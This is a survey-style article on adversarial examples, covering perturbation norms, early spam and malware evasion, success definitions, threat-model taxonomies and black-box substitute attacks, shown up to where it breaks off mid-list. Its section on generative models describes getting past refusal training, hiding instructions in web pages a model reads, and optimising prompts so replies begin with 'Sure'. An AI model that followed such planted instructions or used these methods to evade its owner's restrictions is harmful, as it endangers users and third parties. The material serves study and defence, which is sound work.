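# Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning: Threat Models and the Case for Intrinsic Vulnerability

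## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In the best-known case, a neural network that labels most photographs correctly mislabels an altered photograph that looks identical to the original to a person comparing the two. Programmers of spam filters had met similar tricks in the early 2000s. Adversarial examples drew wide attention in 2013 and 2014, when researchers found that the deep networks then setting records in image recognition had the same weakness. Much of the research since then has tried to describe attackers precisely and to determine whether better training can remove the weakness or whether any learner whose inputs have very many dimensions must have it. The latter question is still open in 2026.

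### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. Researchers tried many of the early attacks on MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Recording the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 gives 784 numbers per image. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, so a 32 by 32 image gives 3,072. The list is a vector x, and its length is the input dimension, n, so each image is a point in a space with n axes.

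A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every such point. A neural network passes x through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions to compute a vector F(x) with one probability for each possible label. Its prediction f(x) is the label with the highest probability. The weights in the sums are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. The usual loss for image recognition, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.92 gives a loss of about 0.08, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

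The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each quantity it depends on increases slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation, with the weights held fixed, gives the gradient with respect to the input, which an attacker can use to decide which pixels to brighten and which to darken. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) describe the early attacks as taking gradients that would ordinarily update the network and using them to update the image instead.

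The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the altered input x′ and the original x, and attackers want it small. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) lists three usual measures of its size. The L0 norm counts the values that changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest single change. For example, changing a four-pixel image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4) gives the perturbation (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0). The top row of the table gives its three sizes.

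| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 on each of 4 values | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 on each of 3,072 values | 3,072 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The norms rank these perturbations differently. A change of 0.01 to every value of a small colour picture is hard to see. It is the smallest of the three perturbations by L∞ but the largest by the other two norms.

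### From spam filters to deep networks

In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to the habit of dating it from 2014. They start in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it easy to read. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. Such a filter adds up a weight for every word, so spammers misspelled the words that counted against them and added words common in legitimate mail. In 2005 they began to put the message inside an attached image. When filters began extracting the text, spammers added noise to the images.

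These attacks relied on knowing which words the filter weighed. In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (online since 2017), gave a general recipe for any classifier whose score has a gradient. Let g(x) be that score, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones, and let x⁰ be the malicious input that the attacker wants to get through. The attacker solves

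minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is a distance suited to the application and d_max the most change the attacker can afford. The algorithm computes the gradient of g at the current point, takes a short step against it, moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region if the step has left it, and repeats until progress stops. Biggio and colleagues had a reason for minimising g outright, where merely getting it below zero would count as evasion: a defender can stop an input that only just crosses the line by shifting the threshold a little.

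Their main test was against a detector of malware in PDF files, which counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. An attacker can add objects to a PDF freely but cannot easily delete them without breaking the file, so the attack was allowed only to raise counts. Adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period. The gradient of a linear score is its weights, which are the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the most favourable keyword until it hit the cap on that count, then moved to the next. The attack did only slightly worse when the attacker had never seen the detector's parameters and trained a substitute on 100 sample files labelled by querying the detector.

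Neural networks misleadingly looked much safer in the same test because the search stalled. Their score was almost flat far from the boundary between the classes, which left the search almost no slope to follow. The search succeeded when Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew it towards known legitimate files.

At the end of 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the problem to deep image recognition and introduced the name "adversarial examples". They asked for the smallest change that would turn a given image x into a chosen wrong label l:

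minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The last condition keeps every pixel within the range of real brightness values. The label condition makes the problem very hard to solve directly, so they moved it into the quantity to be minimised. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives the substitute problem as minimising c‖x − x′‖₂² + loss(x′, l), where the loss is low when the network assigns l a high probability. If the constant c is too large, the label may not change, but reducing c allows a larger perturbation, so a search over c finds a good compromise. For each value of c, a standard optimiser, L-BFGS, uses gradients to minimise the sum.

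On MNIST, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root-mean-square) reduced a network's accuracy on the altered digits to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. The direction of the change therefore mattered far more than its size. On photographs the changes were invisible, and in one case a network classified an altered picture of a vehicle as an ostrich.

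Szegedy and colleagues also found that an adversarial example made on one model often fools another, a property called transfer. To rule out shared training data as the explanation, they split the MNIST training set in half and trained networks on each part. The effect persisted but was weaker than later summaries tend to suggest. Networks trained on one half misclassified 5.1 to 8.2% of the examples made on a network trained on the other half, compared with 2 to 3% of unaltered digits. When the researchers amplified the same perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, the error rates rose to between 22 and 50%, while random noise of that size had almost no effect.

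Their first guess was that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability. Such pockets would almost never turn up in a test set, which would explain the networks' good scores, but they would lie close to practically every input, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that the same experiments also found shallow softmax regression models to be vulnerable, which fits this explanation badly. Such a model has no hidden layers and divides the input space with flat boundaries, so it cannot form scattered pockets. The paper attributed the vulnerability to near-linear behaviour and derived from it a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method.

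### The crafting problem

Both discoveries come down to optimisation, from opposite ends. Biggio and colleagues fixed the size of the change and looked for the worst result. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the result and looked for the smallest change, and Papernot and colleagues put this version in its most general form:

arg min ‖δ‖ subject to F(x + δ) = Y*,

where Y* is whatever output the attacker wants and the norm is any that suits the inputs. Later work mostly took the other route, with a perturbation budget ε in a stated norm: find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes the classifier err.

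An attacker cannot count on solving either form exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many local minima as a function of the input and a search may stop at one that is not the lowest. The size of the perturbation an attack finds is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest that exists, and a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. The flat scores in the PDF experiment are an early example of this problem.

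### Three definitions of success

So far "errs" has gone undefined. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, noticed that the literature was using three different tests for it. Write c(x) for the true label of x. An altered input x′ within the budget is a successful adversarial example

- by *prediction change*, if f(x′) ≠ f(x), so that the classifier's answer has moved;
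- by *corrupted instance*, if f(x′) ≠ c(x), so that the answer differs from the original's true label;
- by *error region*, if f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so that the answer is wrong for the altered input itself.

All three agree if the classifier was right about the original and the change does not alter the true label. If either condition fails, they can disagree. Suppose an input is a single brightness value, values of 0.50 and above are truly "light", lower values are truly "dark", and the attacker may change an input by 0.02.

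| Classifier says "light" from | Change | Prediction | True label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.61 → 0.59 | light → dark | light → light | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.50 (perfect) | 0.51 → 0.49 | light → dark | light → dark | yes | yes | no |
| 0.60 | 0.49 → 0.51 | dark → dark | dark → light | no | no | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.59 → 0.61 | dark → light | light → light | yes | no | no |

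The top row shows the ordinary case. In the row below it, the classifier is perfect and changes its answer because the right answer has changed, yet two of the definitions count this as a successful attack. For an input on the true boundary, even the smallest perturbation budget is enough. Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples, because it has no errors for an attacker to push inputs towards.

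Moving from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the true label but not the prediction, and only the error-region test detects this mistake. In the bottom row, the prediction-change test counts the perturbation as a success for the attacker even though it corrects a misclassified input.

Diochnos and colleagues worked out an example in which such cases dominate. Inputs are random strings of bits. The true label is "yes" when every bit on a certain list equals 1, and the classifier has learned a list of its own. Robustness is the average number of bits an attacker must flip. If the classifier's list has k bits, its robustness under the prediction-change definition is k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. Under the error-region definition, it is at most one more than the length of the shorter list, provided the lists differ. Suppose the true list has two bits and the learned list has twenty, including those two. The classifier looks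 robust by prediction change, because an attacker needs about ten flips on average. But setting the two relevant bits to 1, which takes about one flip on average, makes the true answer "yes", while the classifier still answers "no" unless the other eighteen bits are also 1. FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, tends to produce overlong lists like this when the true list is short.

For this reason Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region test as the default. The test is hard to apply in practice because it needs the true label of every altered input, and a test set has labels only for the originals. Experiments on images usually use the original's label instead. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, defend this shortcut on the grounds that classifiers are accurate and small perturbations almost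 never change what an image shows, so the three definitions nearly coincide. That seems right for photographs and small budgets. The argument doesn't extend to theorems, because whether a theorem covers perfect classifiers depends on which definition it uses.

Each definition comes with its own adversarial risk, the probability that a randomly drawn input has a successful adversarial example within the budget. For the error region,

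Risk_ε = Pr[there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ c(x′)],

which at ε = 0 is the ordinary error rate. Experimenters more often report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. It equals one minus the corrupted-instance risk, measured on the test set. Both notions concern what exists, whether or not anybody can find it. If an attack leaves 45 of 100 images correctly classified, robust accuracy is at most 45%, and a better attack may bring the figure down.

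### From "imperceptible" to a norm bound

Szegedy and colleagues were struck by changes that nobody could see, but an optimiser can't work directly with visibility, so attacks usually limit the size of a change with a norm instead. A norm has gradients, takes little compute to evaluate and lets laboratories compare results at the same ε. It also substitutes for the missing true labels, because if every image within ε of a cat is assumed to show a cat, nobody has to check the altered images. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) instead has people repeatedly pick the candidates they prefer during the search. This method converged in a few rounds, but it needs a person for every attack.

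These norms are a poor measure of how different two images look to a person. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives the example of shifting a picture by one pixel, which a viewer barely notices but which is a large perturbation in any of these norms for most images. If the picture is a 32-by-32 greyscale pattern of alternating black and white columns, the shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so the L∞ change is 1 and the L2 change is 32, both the maximum possible. A change that is small in norm can also alter what a person sees, as when a few dark pixels in the right place turn a 3 into an 8. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that images from two different categories can be very close in norm, and that a norm gives every pixel equal weight although people attend more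 to edges and salient regions.

The behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) suggests that a better choice of p would not fix this. No norm from p = 0 to p = ∞ fitted human perception, and neither did three more elaborate measures, including one based on a deep network's internal representation. The paper also surveyed 32 publications on attacks, of which 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. Half of the 27 used the norms because other papers did, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception.

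So a model with high robust accuracy at some ε has not been tested against every imperceptible change, and it may still fail on a small rotation. A failure within the budget is usually good evidence of a real fault, provided that ε is too small for the perturbation to change the true label. For malware, the altered file must still run, but whether the change is perceptible hardly matters because nobody looks at the file.

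### Images with no original

A norm bound also needs an original to measure from, and some inputs that fool networks have none. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, bred images by artificial evolution. They randomly mutated a population of pictures and kept, for each label, the picture a network scored highest. This produced patterns and static instead of the recognisable objects they had hoped for. The network gave these images near-certain labels, though no person would take them for the objects named. On MNIST, the images reached 99.99% confidence for every digit in fewer than 50 generations. AlexNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories, was harder to fool when evolution mutated pixels one by one. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was about 22%, though 45 categories had an image above 99%. A second encoding,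 which favours regular patterns, raised the median to 88% in 5,000 generations.

Papernot and colleagues treat these "fooling images" as attacks that have a target label but no source class. The three definitions fit them poorly. There is no original input, so there is no f(x) or c(x) to compare with, and the error-region test applies only if "none of these" counts as a true label. The networks could not give that answer, because they had to divide their probabilities among digits or objects for any input.

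Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation was that a classifier learns only where to draw the lines between classes. The region on one side of a line can be much larger than the part that real images occupy, and an input far from any line gets a confident label however little it resembles the training data. They also tried adding a "fooling image" class and retraining. This failed on MNIST, where after 15 rounds evolution still produced new images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%, probably because evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

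## Threat models and the attacker's goal

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines it more briefly as a profile of attackers that describes their motivation and capabilities. The paper pairs this profile with a security goal, a requirement whose violation compromises something the owner wants to protect. Someone who calls a classifier robust is then claiming that no attacker who fits the profile can violate the goal, though other attackers might.

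### One defence, four attackers

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to read handwritten digits on cheques, and defends it by first rounding every pixel to black or white. One image shows a 3. Of its 784 pixels, 770 have a brightness below 0.4 or above 0.6, and the other 14, along the edge of the pen stroke, lie in between. The network will keep classifying the image as a 3 unless at least 20 of the rounded pixels flip.

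An attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.1 can flip at most the 14 grey ones, because rounding erases the change everywhere else. The label stays the same however much this attacker knows about the network. Rounding doesn't stop an attacker who may change only 20 pixels, but by any amount, because it doesn't undo a change from white to black. Knowledge of the network matters here, since an attacker with its parameters can search for 20 pixels that would change the label, while picking 20 at random will probably fail.

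The attacker's goal matters just as much. If changes are again limited to 0.1 per pixel, flipping the 14 grey pixels might lower the network's probability for "3" from 0.80 to 0.45. That would not make the bank read an 8, but if the bank sends every digit with a probability below 0.70 to a clerk, it would help an attacker who wants to overwhelm the clerks. An attacker who can add mislabelled cheques to the training data may not need to change this image at all. For this image, the bank could truthfully call its network robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel that aim at a wrong label, but the word "robust" would mislead anyone who took it to cover other goals or kinds of attack.

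### Taxonomies before deep learning

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, drew up a taxonomy that later ones built on. Their running example was an intrusion detector, a program that labels network traffic as normal or hostile. They sorted attacks along three axes:

- *Influence.* A causative attack alters the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished model, or for information about it.
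- *Specificity.* A targeted attack concerns one input or a few. An indiscriminate attack has a looser aim, such as getting any intrusion at all past the detector.
- *Security violation.* An integrity attack gets hostile inputs labelled as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable.

Each of the three axes has two options, which gives eight classes of attack, though Barreno and colleagues treat specificity as a continuous scale. Most authors now call causative attacks on the data "poisoning" and exploratory attacks that get an altered input past a model "evasion."

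The 2010 paper linked the kinds of violation more closely to kinds of error. Integrity attacks work through missed detections, and availability attacks usually work through false alarms. Barreno and colleagues illustrated the scheme with a spam filter.

| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: legitimate mail gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless messages that share the words of a coming spam campaign, so that the filter learns to accept them | Send spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to reject ordinary mail |
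| Exploratory | Disguise the telltale words or swap them for rarer synonyms | Send spam under the victim's address, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |

Their example of a harmless message that uses the same words as spam is "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The spam that follows it is "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" A filter that only checks which words are present cannot tell the two apart.

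They also wrote the attack as a game, which makes the role of each axis explicit. In the exploratory version, the defender chooses a learning algorithm H and the attacker chooses a procedure for generating test inputs. Training on a dataset X produces the classifier f = H(X). The attacker's procedure, using whatever information it has about X and f, then yields a test set E, and the defender pays

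Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over the pairs (x, y) in E,

where C is the cost of answering f(x) when the true label is y. In the causative version the attacker also chooses a procedure that shapes X. Influence therefore determines which moves the attacker has, and the other two axes determine where the costs lie. An integrity attack puts high costs on missed detections, and a targeted attack puts them on a small number of inputs.

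The taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues has no axis for the attacker's knowledge. They assumed that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often something about the training data, following the common principle in computer security that it is safer to overestimate an attacker than to underestimate one. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, kept the three axes and added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses a model's responses to infer confidential information used in training. They also discussed the limits of an attacker's knowledge, but outside the taxonomy. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) made knowledge of the system a separate part of their attacker model, alongside the attacker's goal, capability to change the data, and strategy, which is the plan for using that knowledge and capability to achieve the goal.

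### The two-axis chart of 2015

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of attacks on deep networks that excluded tampering with training. The horizontal axis of their chart lists four goals, from lowering the network's confidence to making it assign a chosen label to a chosen image. The vertical axis, labeled "capabilities", lists five levels, from full knowledge of the network and its training data down to a collection of past inputs and outputs. The attack they describe requires the network's structure and weights, but not its training data, and pursues the most demanding of the four goals.

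The five levels mostly describe what the attacker knows. They therefore group an attacker who knows every weight but can alter only ten pixels with one who knows every weight and can repaint the whole image. The scheme of Biggio, Fumera and Roli distinguishes the two by treating knowledge and capability separately. This works better for stating a security claim, because a company may be able to keep its weights secret but have no control over how far people alter the images they send in. Combining knowledge and capability still has some logic, because being able to submit inputs and read the answers is both a capability and a source of information.

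### From the model to the system

The following year, in *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) widened the subject from the model to the system around it. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a label for survey papers in computer security.) They still grouped information with actions under "capabilities", but added the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can interfere. In a car that reads traffic signs, the attack surface includes the sign, the camera, the image file, the pre-processing, the model, its output probabilities and the brakes. Many attacks in the literature change the model's input directly, but an attacker who puts paint or stickers on the sign needs a change that survives the camera and the pre-processing.

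Papernot and colleagues classify attackers' goals using the classic computer security triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Attacks on confidentiality try to expose the model or its training data. Attacks on integrity make the model produce outputs the attacker chooses, and attacks on availability keep people from getting meaningful outputs or from using the system at all. The 2016 paper adds privacy as a fourth property. In the version of *SoK* published in 2018, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues distinguish privacy from confidentiality using a trust model, which describes how far data owners, system builders, users and others with access to the system can trust one another. For example, a trading firm that does not trust its model's users wants the model kept confidential, while patients whose records trained a diagnostic model want privacy from the model's other users.

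The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since tried to settle the terminology in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guidance report numbered AI 100-2. The March 2025 edition followed one from January 2024. The report classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so it again treats knowledge and capability separately. For models that predict labels or numbers, the goals are to break availability, integrity or privacy, and the report counts the model's confidentiality as part of privacy. The capabilities include control over training data, test inputs, source code or the model itself, and query access to the model.

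This scheme classes adversarial examples as integrity attacks on a deployed model, but the categories interact. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers often extract a model's parameters so that they can mount stronger attacks. A breach of confidentiality can give the weights to an attacker who knew almost nothing about the model, and a claim of robustness that assumed the weights were secret then no longer applies.

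### Four goals as conditions on the output

All four goals on the 2015 chart concern integrity. Papernot and colleagues describe them in words, but they translate readily into conditions on the output vector F(x′), whose entries are the probabilities of the labels. Let s be the label the network gives the original x, and let t be a different label that the attacker has chosen. Ignoring ties, the attacker achieves

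- *confidence reduction* if F_s(x′) < F_s(x);
- *misclassification* if F_j(x′) > F_s(x′) for at least one label j other than s;
- *targeted misclassification* if F_t(x′) > F_j(x′) for every label j other than t, where x′ may be any input the attacker cares to make;
- *source/target misclassification* if the same inequalities hold and x′ is an altered version of a given x with label s.

The table shows these for the bank's image of a 3, using invented numbers and 8 as the attacker's chosen label. Images A, B and C are altered versions of the original, and the speckles are a pattern made from scratch.

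| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3 | .01 | .01 | .05 | **.80** | .00 | .06 | .00 | .01 | .05 | .01 | – |
| Image A | .02 | .02 | .12 | **.45** | .01 | .20 | .01 | .03 | .12 | .02 | confidence reduction |
| Image B | .02 | .01 | .10 | .33 | .01 | **.38** | .01 | .02 | .10 | .02 | confidence reduction, misclassification |
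| Image C | .01 | .01 | .06 | .30 | .01 | .12 | .02 | .01 | **.44** | .02 | all four |
| Speckles | .00 | .00 | .01 | .01 | .00 | .01 | .00 | .00 | **.97** | .00 | targeted misclassification |

The network still labels image A a "3", but with much less confidence. It labels image B a "5", which is enough for an attacker who wants any error, but not for one who wants an "8". Misclassification only requires one of the nine other labels to score higher than "3", so the attacker can push whichever label rises most easily. To get an "8", the attacker must make that label score higher than all nine others.

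An attack that achieves source/target misclassification also achieves both misclassification and targeted misclassification, as with image C, which is no longer classified as a 3 and is now classified as an 8. Neither of those two goals implies the other. Image B is misclassified, but not as the target class, while the speckles are classified as the target class but had no earlier label.

Misclassification implies confidence reduction if the network gave the original label s a probability of at least 0.5. After the attack, some other label has a higher probability than s, and the two cannot add up to more than 1, so the probability of s must have dropped below 0.5. If the network was less confident at the start, the implication can fail. Suppose "3" leads at first with 0.30, and the attack raises it to 0.35 but raises "8" to 0.40. The label has changed although the probability of the original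 label went up. Confidence reduction can also be read a second way, because Papernot and colleagues describe its effect as introducing ambiguity between classes. On that reading, the highest probability in the vector has to fall, whichever label holds it, and an attack that turned the 3 into an 8 with a probability of 0.97 would not qualify.

The four goals cannot be strictly ranked by difficulty. Making speckles that the network labels "8" can be easier than getting any wrong label for a given photograph, because the speckles need not resemble anything. The goal that looks weakest is also not always the least harmful. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues gave the example of an intrusion detector that raises an alarm only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.90, an attacker who lowers the probability of "intrusion" from 0.95 to 0.85 silences the alarm without changing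 the label.

The meaning of "targeted" varies across this literature. In the taxonomies of 2006 and 2010, it means that the attacker cares about particular inputs, so a spammer with one specific message to deliver is running a targeted attack. In the 2015 paper, it means that the attacker wants a particular output and need not start from a given image. Papernot and colleagues noted in 2018 that other authors were using "targeted" for source/target misclassification and "untargeted" for plain misclassification, and this has become the usual sense. The newer distinction disappears when there are only two labels, because the only wrong label for spam is the one the spammer wants.

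### Cases that strain the list

Papernot and colleagues classify the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, which are not made by altering an original image, as targeted misclassification. But the condition on the output vector is too weak to distinguish these images from genuine members of the target class t. A genuine handwritten 8 also meets it when t is 8. The goal must also require that the input is not really a t, which depends on the input's true label and cannot be determined from the output vector.

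People also disagree about whether such images matter for security. The 2016 survey plays them down because a person would not put them in any of the classes. That argument is reasonable if a person will look at the image. It is weaker for a lock that opens whenever a face-recognition system reports a match, because a pattern resembling nobody would open it as well as a forged portrait would. The same survey counts false matches in face recognition as attacks on integrity.

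A malware filter has only two labels, so misclassification and source/target misclassification coincide for any given file. The 2015 chart treats passing malware off as harmless and getting a harmless file blocked as the same kind of event, with s and t exchanged. But the filter's owner may consider one missed piece of malware worse than a thousand false alarms. The cost function of Barreno and colleagues can represent this difference because it assigns a separate cost to each combination of true label and answer. It can also represent the goal of their unscrupulous merchant, who wants customers' traffic to a competitor's online shop blocked as intrusions and gains nothing from a missed detection.

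The taxonomies classify the merchant's attack differently. By the 2010 definitions it violates availability, since it works through false alarms. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as disrupting other people's timely and reliable access to the service, and an integrity violation as forcing a system to produce predictions that suit the attacker. A single false alarm seems to fit their definition of an integrity violation. The link between integrity and missed detections also depends on which label counts as "positive". An attacker gets past an intrusion detector through a false negative, because a positive there means danger, but gets past the face-recognition lock through a false positive, because a positive there means a match.

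The four goals are least suited to describing an attack meant to flood a system with errors, because each goal is a condition on one output, while a flood depends on how many outputs are wrong. Papernot and colleagues consider availability ill defined for a model on its own, but meaningful for the system that contains it. In one of their examples, altered camera images make a self-driving car stop immediately on a motorway. The model has made an ordinary mistake about an image, but the drivers behind the car can't use the road. The bank's clerks are affected in a similar way, since each cheque involves only a modest loss of confidence and the damage comes from the number of cheques.

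An attacker can cause a flood of errors more easily by poisoning the training data. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, in which the attacker sends messages containing a very large vocabulary, up to every word in the victim's language. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, it scores every word in them as more suspicious and starts to filter out legitimate mail. The attack worked well in their experiments even when these messages made up a small percentage of the training set. The victim is then likely to turn the filter off and see the attacker's advertisements, so an availability attack can achieve the goal of an integrity attack, which is to get spam to the victim.

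Attackers without access to training have rarely targeted the availability of the learning component. Barreno and colleagues suspected that such attackers had better ways to shut down a service, but they sketched two possible exceptions. An attacker could send intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate host, so a system that blocks the sources of intrusions would block that host. An attacker could also send many emails with images attached, because a filter takes much longer to analyse an image than text. Vassilev and colleagues now list energy-latency attacks, which also exploit processing that takes a lot of time or energy and require only the ability to send queries. Every answer the model gives during such an attack may be correct, so no condition on the output vector could detect the attack.

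### Generative models

A language model's reply to a prompt usually has no single correct label, so conditions on ten probabilities no longer capture what an attacker might want. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues keep availability, integrity and privacy as attacker goals and add misuse enablement, in which the attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on the model's use. The owner may, for example, have trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The definition covers any restriction the owner chooses, because similar techniques work against many different ones.

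In misuse, the attacker is typically the model's own user, who gets the output they asked for, and the possible victims are other people. In an integrity attack, the user may be the victim, as when a third party hides instructions in a web page that the model will read for the user. Vassilev and colleagues treat the ability to alter such outside material as a separate capability, which they call resource control. The same technique may also serve several goals. For example, a carefully worded prompt can extract private information, get past a refusal, or misdirect a system that uses the model to operate other software.

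Success is also harder to judge, because a person or program must assess the content of the reply. Optimisation-based attacks often use a substitute that is easier to compute. They search for a prompt that makes the reply begin with an agreeable word such as "Sure", which is again a condition on the model's output probabilities.

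## What the attacker knows

An attacker who wants a language model's reply to begin with "Sure" needs to compute the probability of that opening, and the 2015 attack on digit recognition requires the network's weights. Attackers without this information must reconstruct it from whatever the system reveals, and the difficulty depends on what they already know.

### Five levels and a tuple

The 2015 chart of Papernot and colleagues has five levels of knowledge, which run only loosely from the strongest attacker to the weakest.

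- *Training data and architecture.* The attacker has the training data, the training algorithm and the finished network, and can re-create everything the defender did.
- *Architecture.* The attacker has the network but not its training data. Most authors use "architecture" for the arrangement of layers alone, but here it includes the weights, so the attacker can run a private copy and compute gradients.
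- *Training data.* The attacker has a surrogate dataset, drawn from the same distribution as the original, but does not know how the network is built. The obvious move is to train a common type of network on it.
- *Oracle.* The attacker can submit any input and see the answer, perhaps a limited number of times.
- *Samples.* The attacker has pairs of inputs and answers but did not choose the inputs.

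Papernot and colleagues compare the last two levels with attacks on ciphers. In a known-plaintext attack, a codebreaker has some messages and their encrypted versions. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the codebreaker picks the messages to be encrypted. Choosing inputs allows controlled comparisons. Two digits from a pile of observed cheques may differ in hundreds of pixels, any of which could explain why the network labels them differently, whereas an attacker with an oracle can submit two images that differ in a single pixel. Papernot and colleagues suspected that observed pairs would be useful only in very large numbers.

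Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm with the objective it minimises, and w the trained parameters. Features are the quantities a classifier computes from a raw input, such as the keyword counts in the PDF detector. A hat marks a component the attacker can only approximate.

- Perfect knowledge is (D, X, f, w).
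- Limited knowledge is (D̂, X, f, ŵ) if the attacker knows the type of algorithm and (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) if not. In both cases the attacker knows the features and trains a model on surrogate data.
- Zero knowledge is (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ).

Even an attacker with "zero" knowledge has some approximate knowledge of the target, because an attacker who knew nothing could not begin. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that runs each file and monitors its behaviour. Adding code that never executes cannot affect this detector, so the attacker must at least find out what kind of feature it uses. With images, the features are the pixels, and anyone attacking a network that classifies animals knows that its training data contained pictures of those animals.

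The table describes the five levels of 2015 in these terms, for a network that reads images.

| Level | Data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters | Answers to chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | exact | known | known | known | unlimited, from a private copy |
| Architecture | none | known | partly known | known | unlimited, from a private copy |
| Training data | surrogate | known | guessed | estimated | none |
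| Oracle | little or none | known | guessed | estimated | yes, perhaps limited |
| Samples | observed pairs | known | guessed | estimated | none |

The tuple has no component for the last column, access to the classifier's answers. Biggio and Roli mention these answers as a way to label surrogate data and refine a model trained on it, but access to them can matter as much as any of the four components.

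### Why the levels do not form a ladder

An attacker with a private copy of a network can do everything an attacker with only oracle access can, because they can run any query on the copy. No similar argument shows whether surrogate data or oracle access makes an attacker stronger. Surrogate data is more useful in one hypothetical case, and oracle access is more useful in another.

Suppose two pixels are both black in every genuine image of one class and both white in every genuine image of the other. The network uses only the left one, and the attacker may change one pixel. An attacker with only surrogate data has to guess which pixel the network uses, because the two always agree. An attacker with an oracle can invert the left pixel of one image, submit the result and see whether the label changes.

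Now suppose that only one of an image's 784 pixels tracks the class, and the network's output depends only on that pixel. An attacker with the dataset can find the pixel without any queries. An attacker with an oracle but only one image must search by inverting half of the remaining candidates at a time, which halves the list with each query. About 25 candidates remain after five queries, and finding the pixel can take ten. Which attacker is stronger therefore depends on the classifier and on how many queries are allowed.

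Serban and colleagues describe the two-way division that most of the literature uses instead. A white-box attacker knows the model completely and can replicate it, while a black-box attacker can only query it. Black-box attackers differ in how many queries they may make and in whether they see the output probabilities or just the label. Authors rarely use the "grey-box" category between the two and often treat it as a special case of black-box.

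### Turning an oracle into a white-box attack

An attacker who can query a model can train a substitute on its answers, use full knowledge of the substitute's weights to craft adversarial examples, and rely on those examples transferring to the original. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used this attack against commercial services in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, with access only to the labels the services returned.

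1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a type of network that suits the task.
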